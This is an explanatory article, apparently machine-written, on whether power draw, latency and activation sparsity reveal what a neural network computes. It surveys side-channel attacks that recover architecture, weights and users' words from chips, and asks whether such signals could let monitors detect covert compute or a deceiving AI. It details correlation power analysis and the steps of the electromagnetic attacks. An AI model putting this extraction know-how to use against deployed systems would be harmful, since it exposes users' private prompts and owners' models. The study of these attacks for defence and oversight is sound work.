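# Can power, latency or activation sparsity reveal what a neural network is computing?

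## How a computation shows up in power, time and sparsity

A side channel is a physical or timing by-product of a computation from which an observer can infer something about that computation. The current a chip draws, the weak electromagnetic field it emits and the time it takes can all depend on the numbers it is processing. Side-channel analysis began in cryptography, where a device can leak a secret key through its power draw even if the cipher it runs is mathematically sound, and was later applied to neural networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of some 30 to 40 studies, groups attacks by whether they tried to recover a network's architecture, its parameters or its users' inputs.

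Other people hope to use the same signals for oversight. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask whether an outside inspector could use a meter on a data centre's power feed to estimate how much computation ran there. A bolder claim is that an AI model must use detectably more energy to deceive, because erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's bound. How much any of these observers can learn depends on what a chip physically does when it runs a network.

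### The forward pass

A neural network in operation is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers that it computes for a particular input, so they change whenever the input does. The work proceeds layer by layer, and each layer, as *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes it, puts the incoming activations through weighted multiplications, accumulations and a nonlinear activation function. For a single output this amounts to

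y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are weights and g is the activation function. A common choice of g, called ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums alone. One trip of an input through all the layers is a forward pass.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They run in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of its reply. In decode, it runs one forward pass for each further token and adds that token to the text. At every layer and position, a list of activations called the hidden state represents the text so far. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the last hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The model multiplies it by a table of weights to score each of 128,256 possible tokens, which takes about 263 million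 multiplications per token written.

These stages are visible from outside the chip. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a small magnetic probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran that model. Their trace, a recording of the magnetic signal over time, shows one large block of activity for prefill and then four repeating blocks for decode, five tokens in all. At higher resolution, the trace of a single token shows the model's 16 layers in sequence, then the scoring step. An observer could count the layers from this trace without learning any of the text.

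An ordinary, "dense" network uses the same weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, a router, which is a small part of the network, sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. One model described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has 48 experts in a layer and picks four for each token, so it uses about 3.2 billion of its 23.1 billion parameters per token. The input therefore determines which weights the chip fetches, as well as the numbers it multiplies them by.

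### Power

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing the bit means charging or discharging the wire and the transistors attached to it, and that takes energy. A wire that keeps its value needs very little. Kimpson and colleagues give the standard formula for the power of such a circuit:

P = αCV²f + P_static

- α is the switching activity, the fraction of the circuit that changes state in one clock cycle. It runs from 0 to 1.
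- C is the total capacitance of the circuit, a measure of how much charge it takes to raise all its wires and transistors by one volt.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second.
- P_static is the power that leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches.

Of these, α is the one that depends directly on the data. Suppose that an eight-bit register, a small storage cell inside the processor, holds 00001111. Writing 00001110 into it flips one bit, while the same instruction writing 11110000 flips all eight and uses more energy. The same happens on a larger scale in a multiplier, which is in effect a series of adders. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) estimates the power of a multiply-and-add unit by counting the bits that switch in it. Some circuits follow a slightly different rule. On the small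 microcontrollers used in *SCA Strikes Back* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2022), the signal from the data bus grows with the number of 1s in the value it carries.

The values a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large networks) processes can change its power draw enough to show up on its own power sensor. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices with 16,384 rows and columns 100 times on an NVIDIA A100. The GPU drew about 239 W on average when all the elements of each matrix had the same value, and about 398 W when the elements were random, close to the chip's rated maximum of 400 W. The program and the number of operations were the same in both cases. A conventional AMD processor, tested with smaller matrices, drew 158 W with identical elements and 188 W with random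 ones.

Data are only one influence on energy use. Kimpson and colleagues varied three influences separately on an A100 and measured the energy per operation. Changing the values changed it by a factor of 1.88, changing where the chip kept the operands by a factor of 1.04, and changing the number format from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers by a factor of 13.5. Someone who has only a wattmeter cannot tell whether a high reading comes from the values, a wider format, or a chip doing more work. These experiments also compare artificial extremes, such as matrices full of zeros and patterns built to flip as many bits as possible. Two ordinary sentences passing through the same model should differ far less in energy use.

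### Time

A neural network's running time often depends on its data, because the data can change which operations run. For example, a layer that keeps the largest of several activations stores a value only when it is larger than the largest so far, so the number of stores varies with the data. Longer answers need more decode steps, and chips or programs that skip multiplications by zero finish sooner when there are more zeros. Running time also depends on the activation function. Batina and colleagues timed four common activation functions on a microcontroller with 2,000 random inputs, and could tell them apart by timing alone.

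A mixture-of-experts model can take different amounts of time to do the same amount of arithmetic. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a test of 100 ways to divide 65,536 rows of activations among 16 experts on one GPU. The GPU generally worked more slowly when the rows were more concentrated on a few experts. Median throughput, relative to a reference run, fell from about 96% for the most even divisions to 89% for the most uneven.

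Power can also turn into time, which is less obvious. Large matrix multiplications routinely push a GPU against its power limit, about 1,000 W on NVIDIA's B200. The chip's firmware then lowers the clock frequency and the voltage until consumption fits under the cap. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, reduce the consequence to a rule of thumb:

t ≈ E / P_cap

where t is the running time, E the energy that the job consumes and P_cap the power limit. A multiplication that consumes 20 joules under a 1,000 W cap takes about 20 milliseconds. If different data brought the consumption down to 15 joules, it would take about 15. Liu and colleagues tested the rule by changing the program and leaving the data alone. Their version of one multiplication needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in NVIDIA's own library, but it consumed 5.6% less energy, and it ran 5.19% faster.

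What looks like the data-driven form of this effect turned up by accident in the Olmo-core work. Two benchmarks of the same multiplication disagreed because one used realistic random weights and the other used whatever values were in uninitialised memory. In a follow-up on an NVIDIA B300, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that a grouped multiplication took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed weights and 18.9 milliseconds, 39% less, with all-zero weights. This was a single run with five timed calls per case, and the experimenters recorded neither power nor clock speed, so the power cap is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Much of the difference comes from using weights as extreme as all zeros, since switching from a normal to a uniform distribution in the same run changed the time by only about 2%.

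An earlier A100 study by Gregersen and colleagues, which the Olmo-core work summarises, fits the power-cap explanation. They chose a matrix size that kept the chip from throttling. Changing the matrix values then changed the power, by nearly 40% in some experiments, while the running time stayed constant to the microsecond. If the explanation is right, data affect power but not running time below the cap. At the cap, power would stay near the limit and the data would affect running time instead, so an observer would learn more from timing the computation than from measuring its power.

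### Sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, or small enough to skip, for a given input. Anyone who can read the activations can count the zeros. An outside observer can detect sparsity only if the zeros change how much work the chip does or how many bits switch during that work.

A layer with 4 inputs and 3 outputs performs 4 × 3 = 12 multiplications, because each output multiplies each of the four inputs by a separate weight. If two of the inputs are zero, their six products are zero whatever the weights are. Hardware that skips zeros does only the other 6 multiplications, while ordinary hardware does all 12 and takes the same number of steps as it would with no zero inputs.

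Ordinary hardware might still draw less power, since zeros could mean fewer flipped bits, but that depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose the inputs pass one at a time through a three-bit register that starts at 000, and each input stays there while the circuit multiplies it by its three weights. In binary, 6 is 110 and 7 is 111.

| Inputs, in order | Sparsity | Multiplications, ordinary hardware | Multiplications, zero-skipping hardware | Bits flipped in the register, ordinary hardware |
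|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 6, 7 | 0% | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 6, 7, 0, 0 | 50% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 0, 7, 0 | 50% | 12 | 6 | 10 |

The input with no zeros flips the fewest bits, and two inputs of equal sparsity differ by a factor of 1.7. A real multiplier has many more places where bits can flip, so the toy count doesn't predict power. But Bhalachandra and colleagues saw the same pattern on the A100. They filled matrices half with zeros and half with random values. When the two alternated finely enough, the GPU drew as much power as it did with fully random matrices. The GPU passed zeros through its circuits like any other value.

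Other designs do treat zeros specially. *FIRESTARTER 2* (2021), a paper on a program for stress-testing processors, cites a patent assigned to Intel for stopping the clock in parts of the multiplier when an operand is zero or infinite. Power then drops even though the instruction is the same. A bug in earlier versions of the program let register values reach infinity, and the processor drew less power than the test was supposed to provoke. So a link between sparsity and power measured on one chip may be absent, or even reversed, on another.

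### Six meanings of "what is it computing?"

Claims about side channels are easy to inflate, because the question of what a network is computing can mean several things. In rough order of difficulty:

1. Kind of workload. Is the chip training a network, answering users' queries, or doing something unrelated such as mining cryptocurrency? Coarse patterns over seconds or minutes may be enough.
2. Architecture. How many layers does the network have, how wide are they, and which activation functions do they use? The answer is the same on every run.
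3. Weights. There may be billions of them, but they too stay the same from run to run, so an observer can record many runs and average the noise away.
4. Inputs and outputs. What did the user write, and which tokens came back? These can change with every run, and an observer may get only one recording.
5. Hidden state or instruction. What does the model represent at a given moment, including an instruction, such as an operator's confidential prompt, that never appears in the output?
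6. Intention. Is the output meant to cause a false belief?

The order is not strict, because it depends on what the observer already has. Alhalawani and colleagues, for instance, estimate the hidden state from a trace, then multiply it by the model's published table of weights to get the output token.

Intention is harder to verify than a weight or a token, which has a definite value against which an observer can check a guess. Deception here means output that a system produces in order to cause a false belief while it represents the truth internally. The same false sentence could also come from ignorance or from a request to write fiction, so a signal that revealed deception would have to distinguish between runs with identical visible output. Someone would first have to establish by other means which of those runs were deceptive.

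### Attackers, monitors and how to score them

An attacker is an outsider who wants something the owner keeps secret. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish passive attackers, who only record, from active ones, who disturb the machine to make it leak more, for instance by manipulating its clock or voltage. They also separate physical access, such as a probe near the chip, from remote access through software. Remote attackers often use a co-resident observer, a program that runs on the same physical device as the computation it observes, for example when cloud customers share a GPU.

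A monitor is the system's owner, or someone acting for the owner, who wants to know what the system is doing. The owner has the weights, knows the prompts and can log the activations directly. The owner can also collect telemetry, the readings a device reports about itself, such as power, utilisation and memory use, with almost no overhead. Although a faint side channel may be an attacker's only way in, a monitor can read the activations instead, so telemetry is worth having only where it takes fewer resources to collect or is harder to falsify.

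An outside inspector needs evidence that is hard to falsify. In Kimpson and colleagues' scenario, the inspector trusts the power meter but nothing inside the machine, and the operator can choose the values, number formats and clock speed to mislead the inspector. We can infer little about that case from laboratory experiments in which the operator cooperates.

Attackers and monitors often rely on profiling. They first record labelled traces from a device when they know what it is running, then train a classifier to match later, unlabelled traces to them. In the attack by Alhalawani and colleagues, the labelled traces come from a reference device that the attacker controls, and the victim's device only has to be within reach of the probe. A classifier trained on one chip, model and set of words may fail if any of these changes.

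The score of such a classifier should be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would achieve. An accuracy of 30% would be a strong signal when choosing among 50 equally common words, where chance is 2%, but 55% may be little better than guessing when there are two equally common classes. Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is more common than another. If 950 of 1,000 runs are honest and 50 are deceptive, a detector that labels every run honest is right 95% of the time but detects none of the deceptive ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, corrects for this. The same detector gets 100% on the honest runs and 0% on the deceptive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level.

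## Laboratory measurements with a probe beside the chip

A small magnetic probe held beside a chip can pick up the activity of one part of it, whereas a meter on the power supply registers everything at once. Researchers first used such probes to recover the architecture and weights of networks. In 2026 they also recovered the words a language model writes.

### Microcontrollers

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, rebuilt several small networks almost completely from such recordings. The networks ran on an 8-bit Atmel microcontroller and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, the kinds of chip found in fitness trackers and smart-home devices. The team opened the chip packaging to get a cleaner signal. Their attacker starts without knowing the architecture but can feed the network random inputs, and so knows the input on every run.

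A microcontroller runs instructions roughly one at a time, so the trace shows the program's steps in order. Each neuron (one output of a layer) appears as a series of multiplications followed by an activation function, and the two have visibly different shapes in the trace. The researchers could count by eye, in one trace, all six neurons between a network's input and output.

Timing then identified the activation function. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds, while softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, took about 814. Two S-shaped functions, sigmoid and tanh, were harder to tell apart because they averaged 189 and 185 microseconds, but tanh sometimes finished in 52 microseconds and sigmoid never took less than 152.

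The boundaries between layers were harder to identify because every layer repeats the same pattern. To find them, the researchers tested whether each neuron belonged to the first layer or the second. A neuron in the first layer multiplies its weights by the network's inputs, while one in the second multiplies them by the first layer's outputs. The researchers tried to recover each neuron's weights under both assumptions and kept the assumption that fitted the traces better. They recovered the weights using correlation analysis, which is also the basis of the later attacks on GPUs.

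### Correlation analysis

One multiplication changes the signal so little that nobody could read a weight off a single noisy trace. Correlation analysis, which comes from attacks on ciphers, compares many traces with many guesses:

1. The attacker picks one multiplication, with a known input and a secret weight, and records the signal at that moment for many different inputs.
2. The attacker guesses a value for the weight. For each input, this guess implies a certain product, and so a certain number of bits that the chip would have set to 1 or flipped.
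3. The attacker calculates how closely these predictions rise and fall with the recorded signal.
4. After doing this for every plausible weight, the attacker keeps the guess with the highest correlation.

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r(w) = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where hᵢ is the number of bits that the guess w predicts for input i, tᵢ is the signal in the matching trace, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated.

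Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the signal grows with the number of 1s in the product. The attacker feeds in five inputs and gets five noisy readings, made up for this example. With a weight of 5, an input of 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s. If the weight were 7, the same input would give 21, or 10101, which has three.

| Input | Signal | Predicted 1s if the weight is 5 | If it is 7 | If it is 13 |
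|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 33 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 11 | 52 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 19 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.99** | **−0.31** | **0.23** |

The correct guess stands out after five readings because the made-up noise is mild. But a weight of 10 would give the same predicted counts as a weight of 5, since doubling a binary number only shifts its digits to the left. Batina and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity. Their 8-bit chip stored each weight as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (the significant digits), and several candidate weights could share nearly the same mantissa. They recovered the mantissa first, then used the sign and exponent to narrow the candidates to one.

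Weights are in one respect easier targets than cryptographic keys, because an attacker needs the exact key but can use an approximate weight. One of the attacks returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, an error that makes almost no difference to a neural network.

Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs and use them as the known inputs for an attack on the second layer. The attacker can reuse the same recordings for each layer, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Recovering a weight took about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and about twice as many on the ARM chip. On the ARM chip, Batina and colleagues rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The original classified 98.16% of test images correctly and the copy 98.15%. They also rebuilt a small network for classifying colour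 photographs, which used a different number format and took up to about 50,000 traces. The original scored 78.47% and the copy 78.11%.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

A GPU runs many threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Their signals add up in the trace, and their timing can vary from one run to the next. In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) recorded traces from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer with a 128-core GPU for devices such as cameras and vehicles. From about a dozen traces, they recovered the number of layers and neurons and the types of activation function. They left the weights, which are harder to recover, to later work.

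Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, then recovered weights from the same board and from its successor, the Jetson Orin Nano. Their target was a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. The GPU can't calculate the whole sum in one step. It builds it up from partial sums:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

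If the attacker already knows sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ, wⱼ is the only unknown. The attacker can try each possible value of wⱼ, predict how many bits flip when sⱼ overwrites sⱼ₋₁ in a register, and pick the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. That weight gives sⱼ, and the attacker moves on to the next one. For 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, there are about 35,000 values to try at each step. If only the finished sum of a nine-weight kernel leaked, the attacker would have to guess all nine weights together, from about 10⁴¹ combinations.

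The attacker needs a second board of the same type to find out where in a trace each partial sum leaks. Horvath and colleagues ran a network on it with one weight fixed, then with that weight changed at random, and looked for the moments when the two sets of traces differed statistically. This method assumes the attacker already knows the architecture.

Beyond the first layer, the GPU on the board that handled 8-bit weights adds four products in a single instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together. That is about 4.3 billion combinations, compared with 256 for one 8-bit weight. The attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero, but Horvath and colleagues had not established whether that would work deep inside a real network.

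Both attacks targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large language models mostly run on tensor cores, which are separate units for multiplying matrices, and these do even more work in parallel. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the attack to tensor cores by making use of that parallelism. One instruction on the Orin Nano multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs. The earlier method predicted the bit flips of one thread and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* adds up the predicted flips for all 16 results:

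P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where each HD, or Hamming distance, is the number of bits that differ between the old and the new contents of one register.

| Study | Board and part of the GPU | What the attack recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, general-purpose cores | 9,564 parameters (16-bit) from two layers | up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, general-purpose cores | 316 parameters (8-bit) from one layer | 300,000 on average, at most 3 million |
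| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | 288 weights (8-bit) from one layer | 100,000 or 300,000 on average; the paper gives both |

*Kraken* contrasts its own figure with the "millions of traces" that the earlier attack required. This comparison is fair for the older board, but the earlier attack needed an average of only 300,000 traces on the Orin Nano, so the gain there is much smaller, if there is any. The new attack did succeed on hardware that is harder to attack and runs at a higher clock speed. Because a convolutional network uses each weight repeatedly within one run, the attacker can also improve the results by combining several moments from the same trace. In one example that combined three moments, the correct weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

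These are still small fractions of real networks. *BarraCUDA* targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of weights. Recording the traces on the Jetson Nano took ten days, aligning them took another day or two, and computing each weight then took six minutes. At that rate, one computer would need more than 11 years to compute a million weights, though the work is easy to divide among many computers. Horvath and colleagues considered a full extraction beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

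An attacker might not need to extract all the weights. Developers often adapt a public language model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights, so an attacker who has the public model would be missing only those. But the near-field attack in *Kraken* doesn't carry over to language models, because it relied on setting individual inputs to zero. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, and a user who chooses the words can't set those numbers one by one.

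*Kraken* also reports measurements of a language model from a distance. The researchers put an antenna up to a metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, with a pane of glass in between, while the card ran the same LLaMA-3.2-1B that Alhalawani and colleagues used. The radiation clearly showed the number of generated tokens. To try to recover weights, the researchers assumed that they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and tested 5,106 candidates for the eighth, using 2 million traces. They did this once in each of three weight matrices, and the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They conclude that weight information does leak at that distance but that exploiting it is "not yet practical".

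### Words from a language model

Alhalawani and colleagues relied on profiling because a word may appear only once in someone's conversation. They collected repeated, labelled traces beforehand, and the classifier then had to identify a word from a single new trace.

The researchers chose 50 words that a person might want to keep private, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". For each trace, they prompted the model to say "hello" followed by one of these words and nothing else, so the word was always the second token of the reply. They recorded 2,415 traces for each word, 120,750 in all, and used 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Each trace covered only the scoring step, which lasted about 22.5 milliseconds and produced about 11 million samples.

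The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the form in which it received these samples. Networks that worked on the raw signal identified 5 to 7% of the words, compared with 2% for guessing, and enlarging them to more than a billion parameters didn't help. The researchers then converted each trace into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and gave it to ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. It identified 97.2% of the words. An observer who had tried only the raw-signal networks would have concluded that the trace contained almost no information about the words.

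The researchers blanked out one part of the spectrogram at a time to find which part the classifier depended on. Hiding a single patch in the middle third of the scoring step, at frequencies below 150 MHz, could reduce accuracy to almost nothing. According to their analysis of the program, the processor multiplies the hidden state by the table of weights during this middle third. Before that it mostly schedules work and loads weights, and afterwards it converts the results to another number format. The signal therefore seems to come from arithmetic on the hidden state.

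This classifier can output only the 50 words on its list. When the researchers gave it traces of medical words from outside the list, it often output a listed word with high confidence. They point out that an eavesdropper could still learn from such a mistake that the conversation was about health.

### Estimating the hidden state

To get beyond a fixed list, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second image-recognition network to estimate the hidden state from the spectrogram. They then decoded the estimate, ĥ, with the model's own public table of weights, W:

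z = Wĥ

The token with the highest score in z is the attacker's best guess. For the 50 profiled words, that guess was right 94.3% of the time. This approach needed more training data than the simple classifier did:

| Labelled traces per word | Correct choice among the 50 words | Correct choice among all 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
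| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Full training set | 97.2% | 94.3% |

With one fixed prompt, the model has the same hidden state every time it is about to write "cancer", so the training set contained only 50 different hidden states. A network could therefore reach 94.3% just by learning to sort traces into 50 groups and output the right list of numbers for each group. Words that were absent from the training set are a harder test.

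The researchers kept back 25 words for this purpose. At first, the true token had a median rank of 1,327 and was among the top 100 in only 11.8% of traces. This was partly because the hidden states of different words resemble one another. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.6, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. A network could therefore get a decent training score by learning what all the states had in common. The researchers subtracted the average state and trained the network to predict what was left, and the median rank improved to 443.

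Until then, the network had been trained to bring its estimate close to the true hidden state. They then trained it instead to score the true token higher than the other 128,255, which is what the attack needs. The true token's median rank fell to 54, and it was among the top 100 in 67% of traces.

The median rank of 54 is far better than the roughly 64,000 expected by chance, but this version of the network never put an unseen word among its top five guesses. For "clinic", an earlier version suggested related words such as "doctor" and "patient". The choice of training words may partly explain this, since a network trained on a health-related list could favour medical terms whatever the trace contained. The network did do better on unseen words from the same field than on others.

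### From the hidden state to the prompt

A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so in principle it also carries information about the prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues first checked how strongly the prompt affects it, using 17 differently worded requests for the same 50 words. Hidden states for the same word under two different requests had an average similarity of 0.82. The average was 0.71 for different words under the same request, and 0.60 when both the word and the request differed. The next word therefore affects the hidden state more than the wording of the request does, but both have an effect.

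They then trained a text-generating network to reconstruct prompts from hidden states. This step needed no probe because they ran about 2.7 million prompts from public datasets through their own copy of the model and saved the hidden state for each. They left all 17 of their own requests out of this training data. Finally, they gave the trained network hidden states they had estimated from electromagnetic traces.

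Across 1,024 test prompts, the average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and the original prompt was 0.82, and the reconstruction contained the private word in 88.7% of cases. When the private word was "pregnancy", the reconstruction read "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim", a fair paraphrase of a request the network had not been trained on. Many of the failures were close, such as "influen" for "influenza" and "sleep" for "sadness".

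This is far from being able to read any prompt that someone might type. The prompts differed only in one word, which was also the word the model was about to write, so anyone who recovered the output word would already know the only part of the prompt that varied. Because the request itself never changed, the test can't show whether a trace would reveal which of two different instructions the model had received. Testing for a hidden instruction would require prompts with different instructions that lead to the same visible word.

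### The laboratory conditions, and larger chips

Alhalawani and colleagues made several choices that a real eavesdropper couldn't make. They fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz, though its speed normally varies. They modified the program to send an electrical signal at the start of the scoring step, so they could line up the traces precisely. They put the probe on the underside of the circuit board, directly below the processor. Their training and test traces also came from the same collection, so the scores don't show how well a classifier trained on one board, or on one day, would work on another.

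They acknowledge most of this and suggest remedies, such as recording the training traces over several sessions and finding the repeating decode blocks by pattern matching, but they report no tests of these remedies. The attack on the full vocabulary also depends on public weights. With a private model, an attacker might still identify words from a profiled list, but would have no table for turning an estimated hidden state into a token.

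Defences exist in principle. All these attacks rely on a given operation happening at a predictable point in the trace, so a program that did its multiplications in a random order each time would make the traces much harder to compare. Another defence, masking, combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number so that the signal no longer follows the value. Batina and colleagues proposed both for small networks and warned that they would slow the computation down. *Kraken* says that metal shielding should be enough to protect against an antenna across the room.

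It is not known whether any of these methods would work on the GPUs that run commercial language models. Alhalawani and colleagues tested only an ordinary processor. They expect GPUs in small devices to be harder to attack because of their higher clock speeds and parallel operation, and leave testing them to future work. Horvath and colleagues thought in *BarraCUDA* that their method could be extended to data-centre GPUs with more effort. An attacker would have to find every active cluster of cores on the chip, and might need several probes to record them all. The largest GPU in these experiments was the RTX 4090 in *Kraken*. In the leakage tests, it processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input at once, so their signals reinforced one another. A commercial service usually batches requests from different people, so an eavesdropper would have to separate one person's request from the rest.

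## Experiments on activation sparsity

The probe attacks targeted individual weights and words. An observer might settle for a coarser measure of how many of a network's activations are zero, but many current language models produce hardly any zeros.

### Where zeros come from

Exact zeros mostly come from the ReLU activation function. In a language model, the place to look for them is the feed-forward layers. These hold more than two-thirds of the parameters and do over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models, according to Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. A modern feed-forward layer computes two lists of numbers from the incoming hidden state x, then combines them:

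g = σ(W_g x)

u = W_u x

y = W_d (u ⊙ g)

Each W is a table of weights, σ is the activation function, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The list g acts as a gate because wherever one of its entries is zero, the matching entry of the product is also zero, whatever u contains. A program could then skip computing that entry of u and skip the weights in W_d that would multiply the zero.

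Most current models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, usually SiLU or GELU, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, explain. SiLU is

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For a sum of −3, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives about −0.14. For −6, SiLU gives about −0.015. These numbers are small, but the chip has to multiply them like any others. Someone counting exact zeros in a model that uses SiLU would find almost none, whatever the input.

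Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many of the small activations a model can do without. Their rule keeps the largest activations, ignoring signs, until they make up a chosen fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Take six activations: 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Their absolute values add up to 10, so with p = 0.9 the rule keeps the first three, and the sparsity is 50%. The researchers tried a range of values of p and recorded the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy on a set of standard tests. These are some of their results for the product u ⊙ g:

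| Model | Base version | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44% | 45% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros. But the zeros exist only if someone runs the model with a rule like this one. They are also awkward to exploit, because computing the product in full already takes more than two-thirds of the layer's work. To save that work, a program has to predict which entries will be small before computing them.

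Cetin and colleagues trained for sparsity by using ReLU and adding a small penalty on the total size of the activations. More than 99% of the feed-forward activations became zero, with a negligible loss in performance. So a model's sparsity can be close to zero, around half or above 99% depending on how it is built and run, before accounting for any effect of the input. Mixture-of-experts models add a coarser kind of sparsity by leaving whole experts unused.

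### Power on chips that multiply zeros anyway

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse changed the power draw of an A100 with a 300 W power limit by up to 38%. They multiplied matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, repeating each multiplication at least 10,000 times. They used ten sets of random values and read the power every 100 milliseconds.

Other properties of the matrices besides zeros also affected power. Filling the matrices from a small set of repeated values lowered power, and so did sorting the values. Sorting lowered power more when it aligned the two matrices so that small values multiplied small values. Raising the average value lowered power in the floating-point formats, while widening the spread of the values made no significant difference.

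Adding zeros to randomly ordered matrices lowered the power, but adding them to sorted matrices initially raised it, with a peak at around 30 to 40% sparsity for the floating-point formats. A plausible reason is that scattered zeros interrupt runs of similar values, as they did in the three-bit register. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that bit flips are the cause, but had not confirmed this, and power did not consistently follow the similarity of the bits across their experiments.

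Power draw should differ between two ordinary sentences by much less than 38%. One reason is that Gregersen and colleagues usually gave both matrices the same kind of pattern, whereas in a running model one matrix holds fixed weights and only the other changes with the input. Differences between chips could also hide the effect of the input. When the researchers' cloud provider moved them to another machine with the same type of GPU, the readings sometimes shifted by as much as 10 W, about 3% of the chip's power limit.

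Energy per operation can vary more than power does. In the A100 comparison by Bhalachandra and colleagues, random values drew 67% more power than identical ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* notes that the random values also slowed the chip from 19.4 to 18.6 trillion operations per second. Together, these differences imply that the random values used about 74% more energy per operation.

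### Programs and chips that skip zeros

Software can make an ordinary GPU skip zeros, but keeping track of where the nonzero values are takes time. As a result, the standard programs for sparse matrices are often slower than plain multiplication, even though they do far less arithmetic. Cetin and colleagues wrote their own programs for NVIDIA's H100 to avoid this slowdown. The first computes the whole gate and stores its nonzero entries and their positions. The second loops over the stored entries and fetches only the weights needed for them.

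This made the forward pass up to 20.5% faster. The gain is small for a network whose activations are 99% zero, partly because the program has to compute the entire gate to find which entries are zero. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, the gate accounts for about a third of the layer's computation.

It also makes the running time depend on the data in a new way, because the loop runs once for every nonzero activation and this number varies between tokens. Cetin and colleagues found that, during training, the highest count for any token was often orders of magnitude above the average. Someone who could time the loop for a single token would learn roughly how many of its activations were nonzero. But a GPU works on many tokens in parallel, so an observer would usually see only their combined effect.

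Some specialised accelerators compress zeros in hardware, for example by writing only the nonzero activations to off-chip memory to reduce traffic. Anyone who can watch that traffic can count the nonzeros, even if encryption hides the values. Hua and colleagues (2018) used an accelerator's memory traffic to work out the structure of the network running on it.

The count can also give away weights. Suppose that a layer computes wx + b from a single input x, where b is a fixed number called the bias, and that the accelerator writes the result to memory only if it is above a threshold t. The attacker can choose x and wants to know w and b:

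1. The attacker raises x gradually until the accelerator starts writing a value. At that point, wx + b = t.
2. If t is 0 and the change comes at x = 4, then 4w + b = 0. This fixes the ratio of b to w, but many pairs of values would fit.
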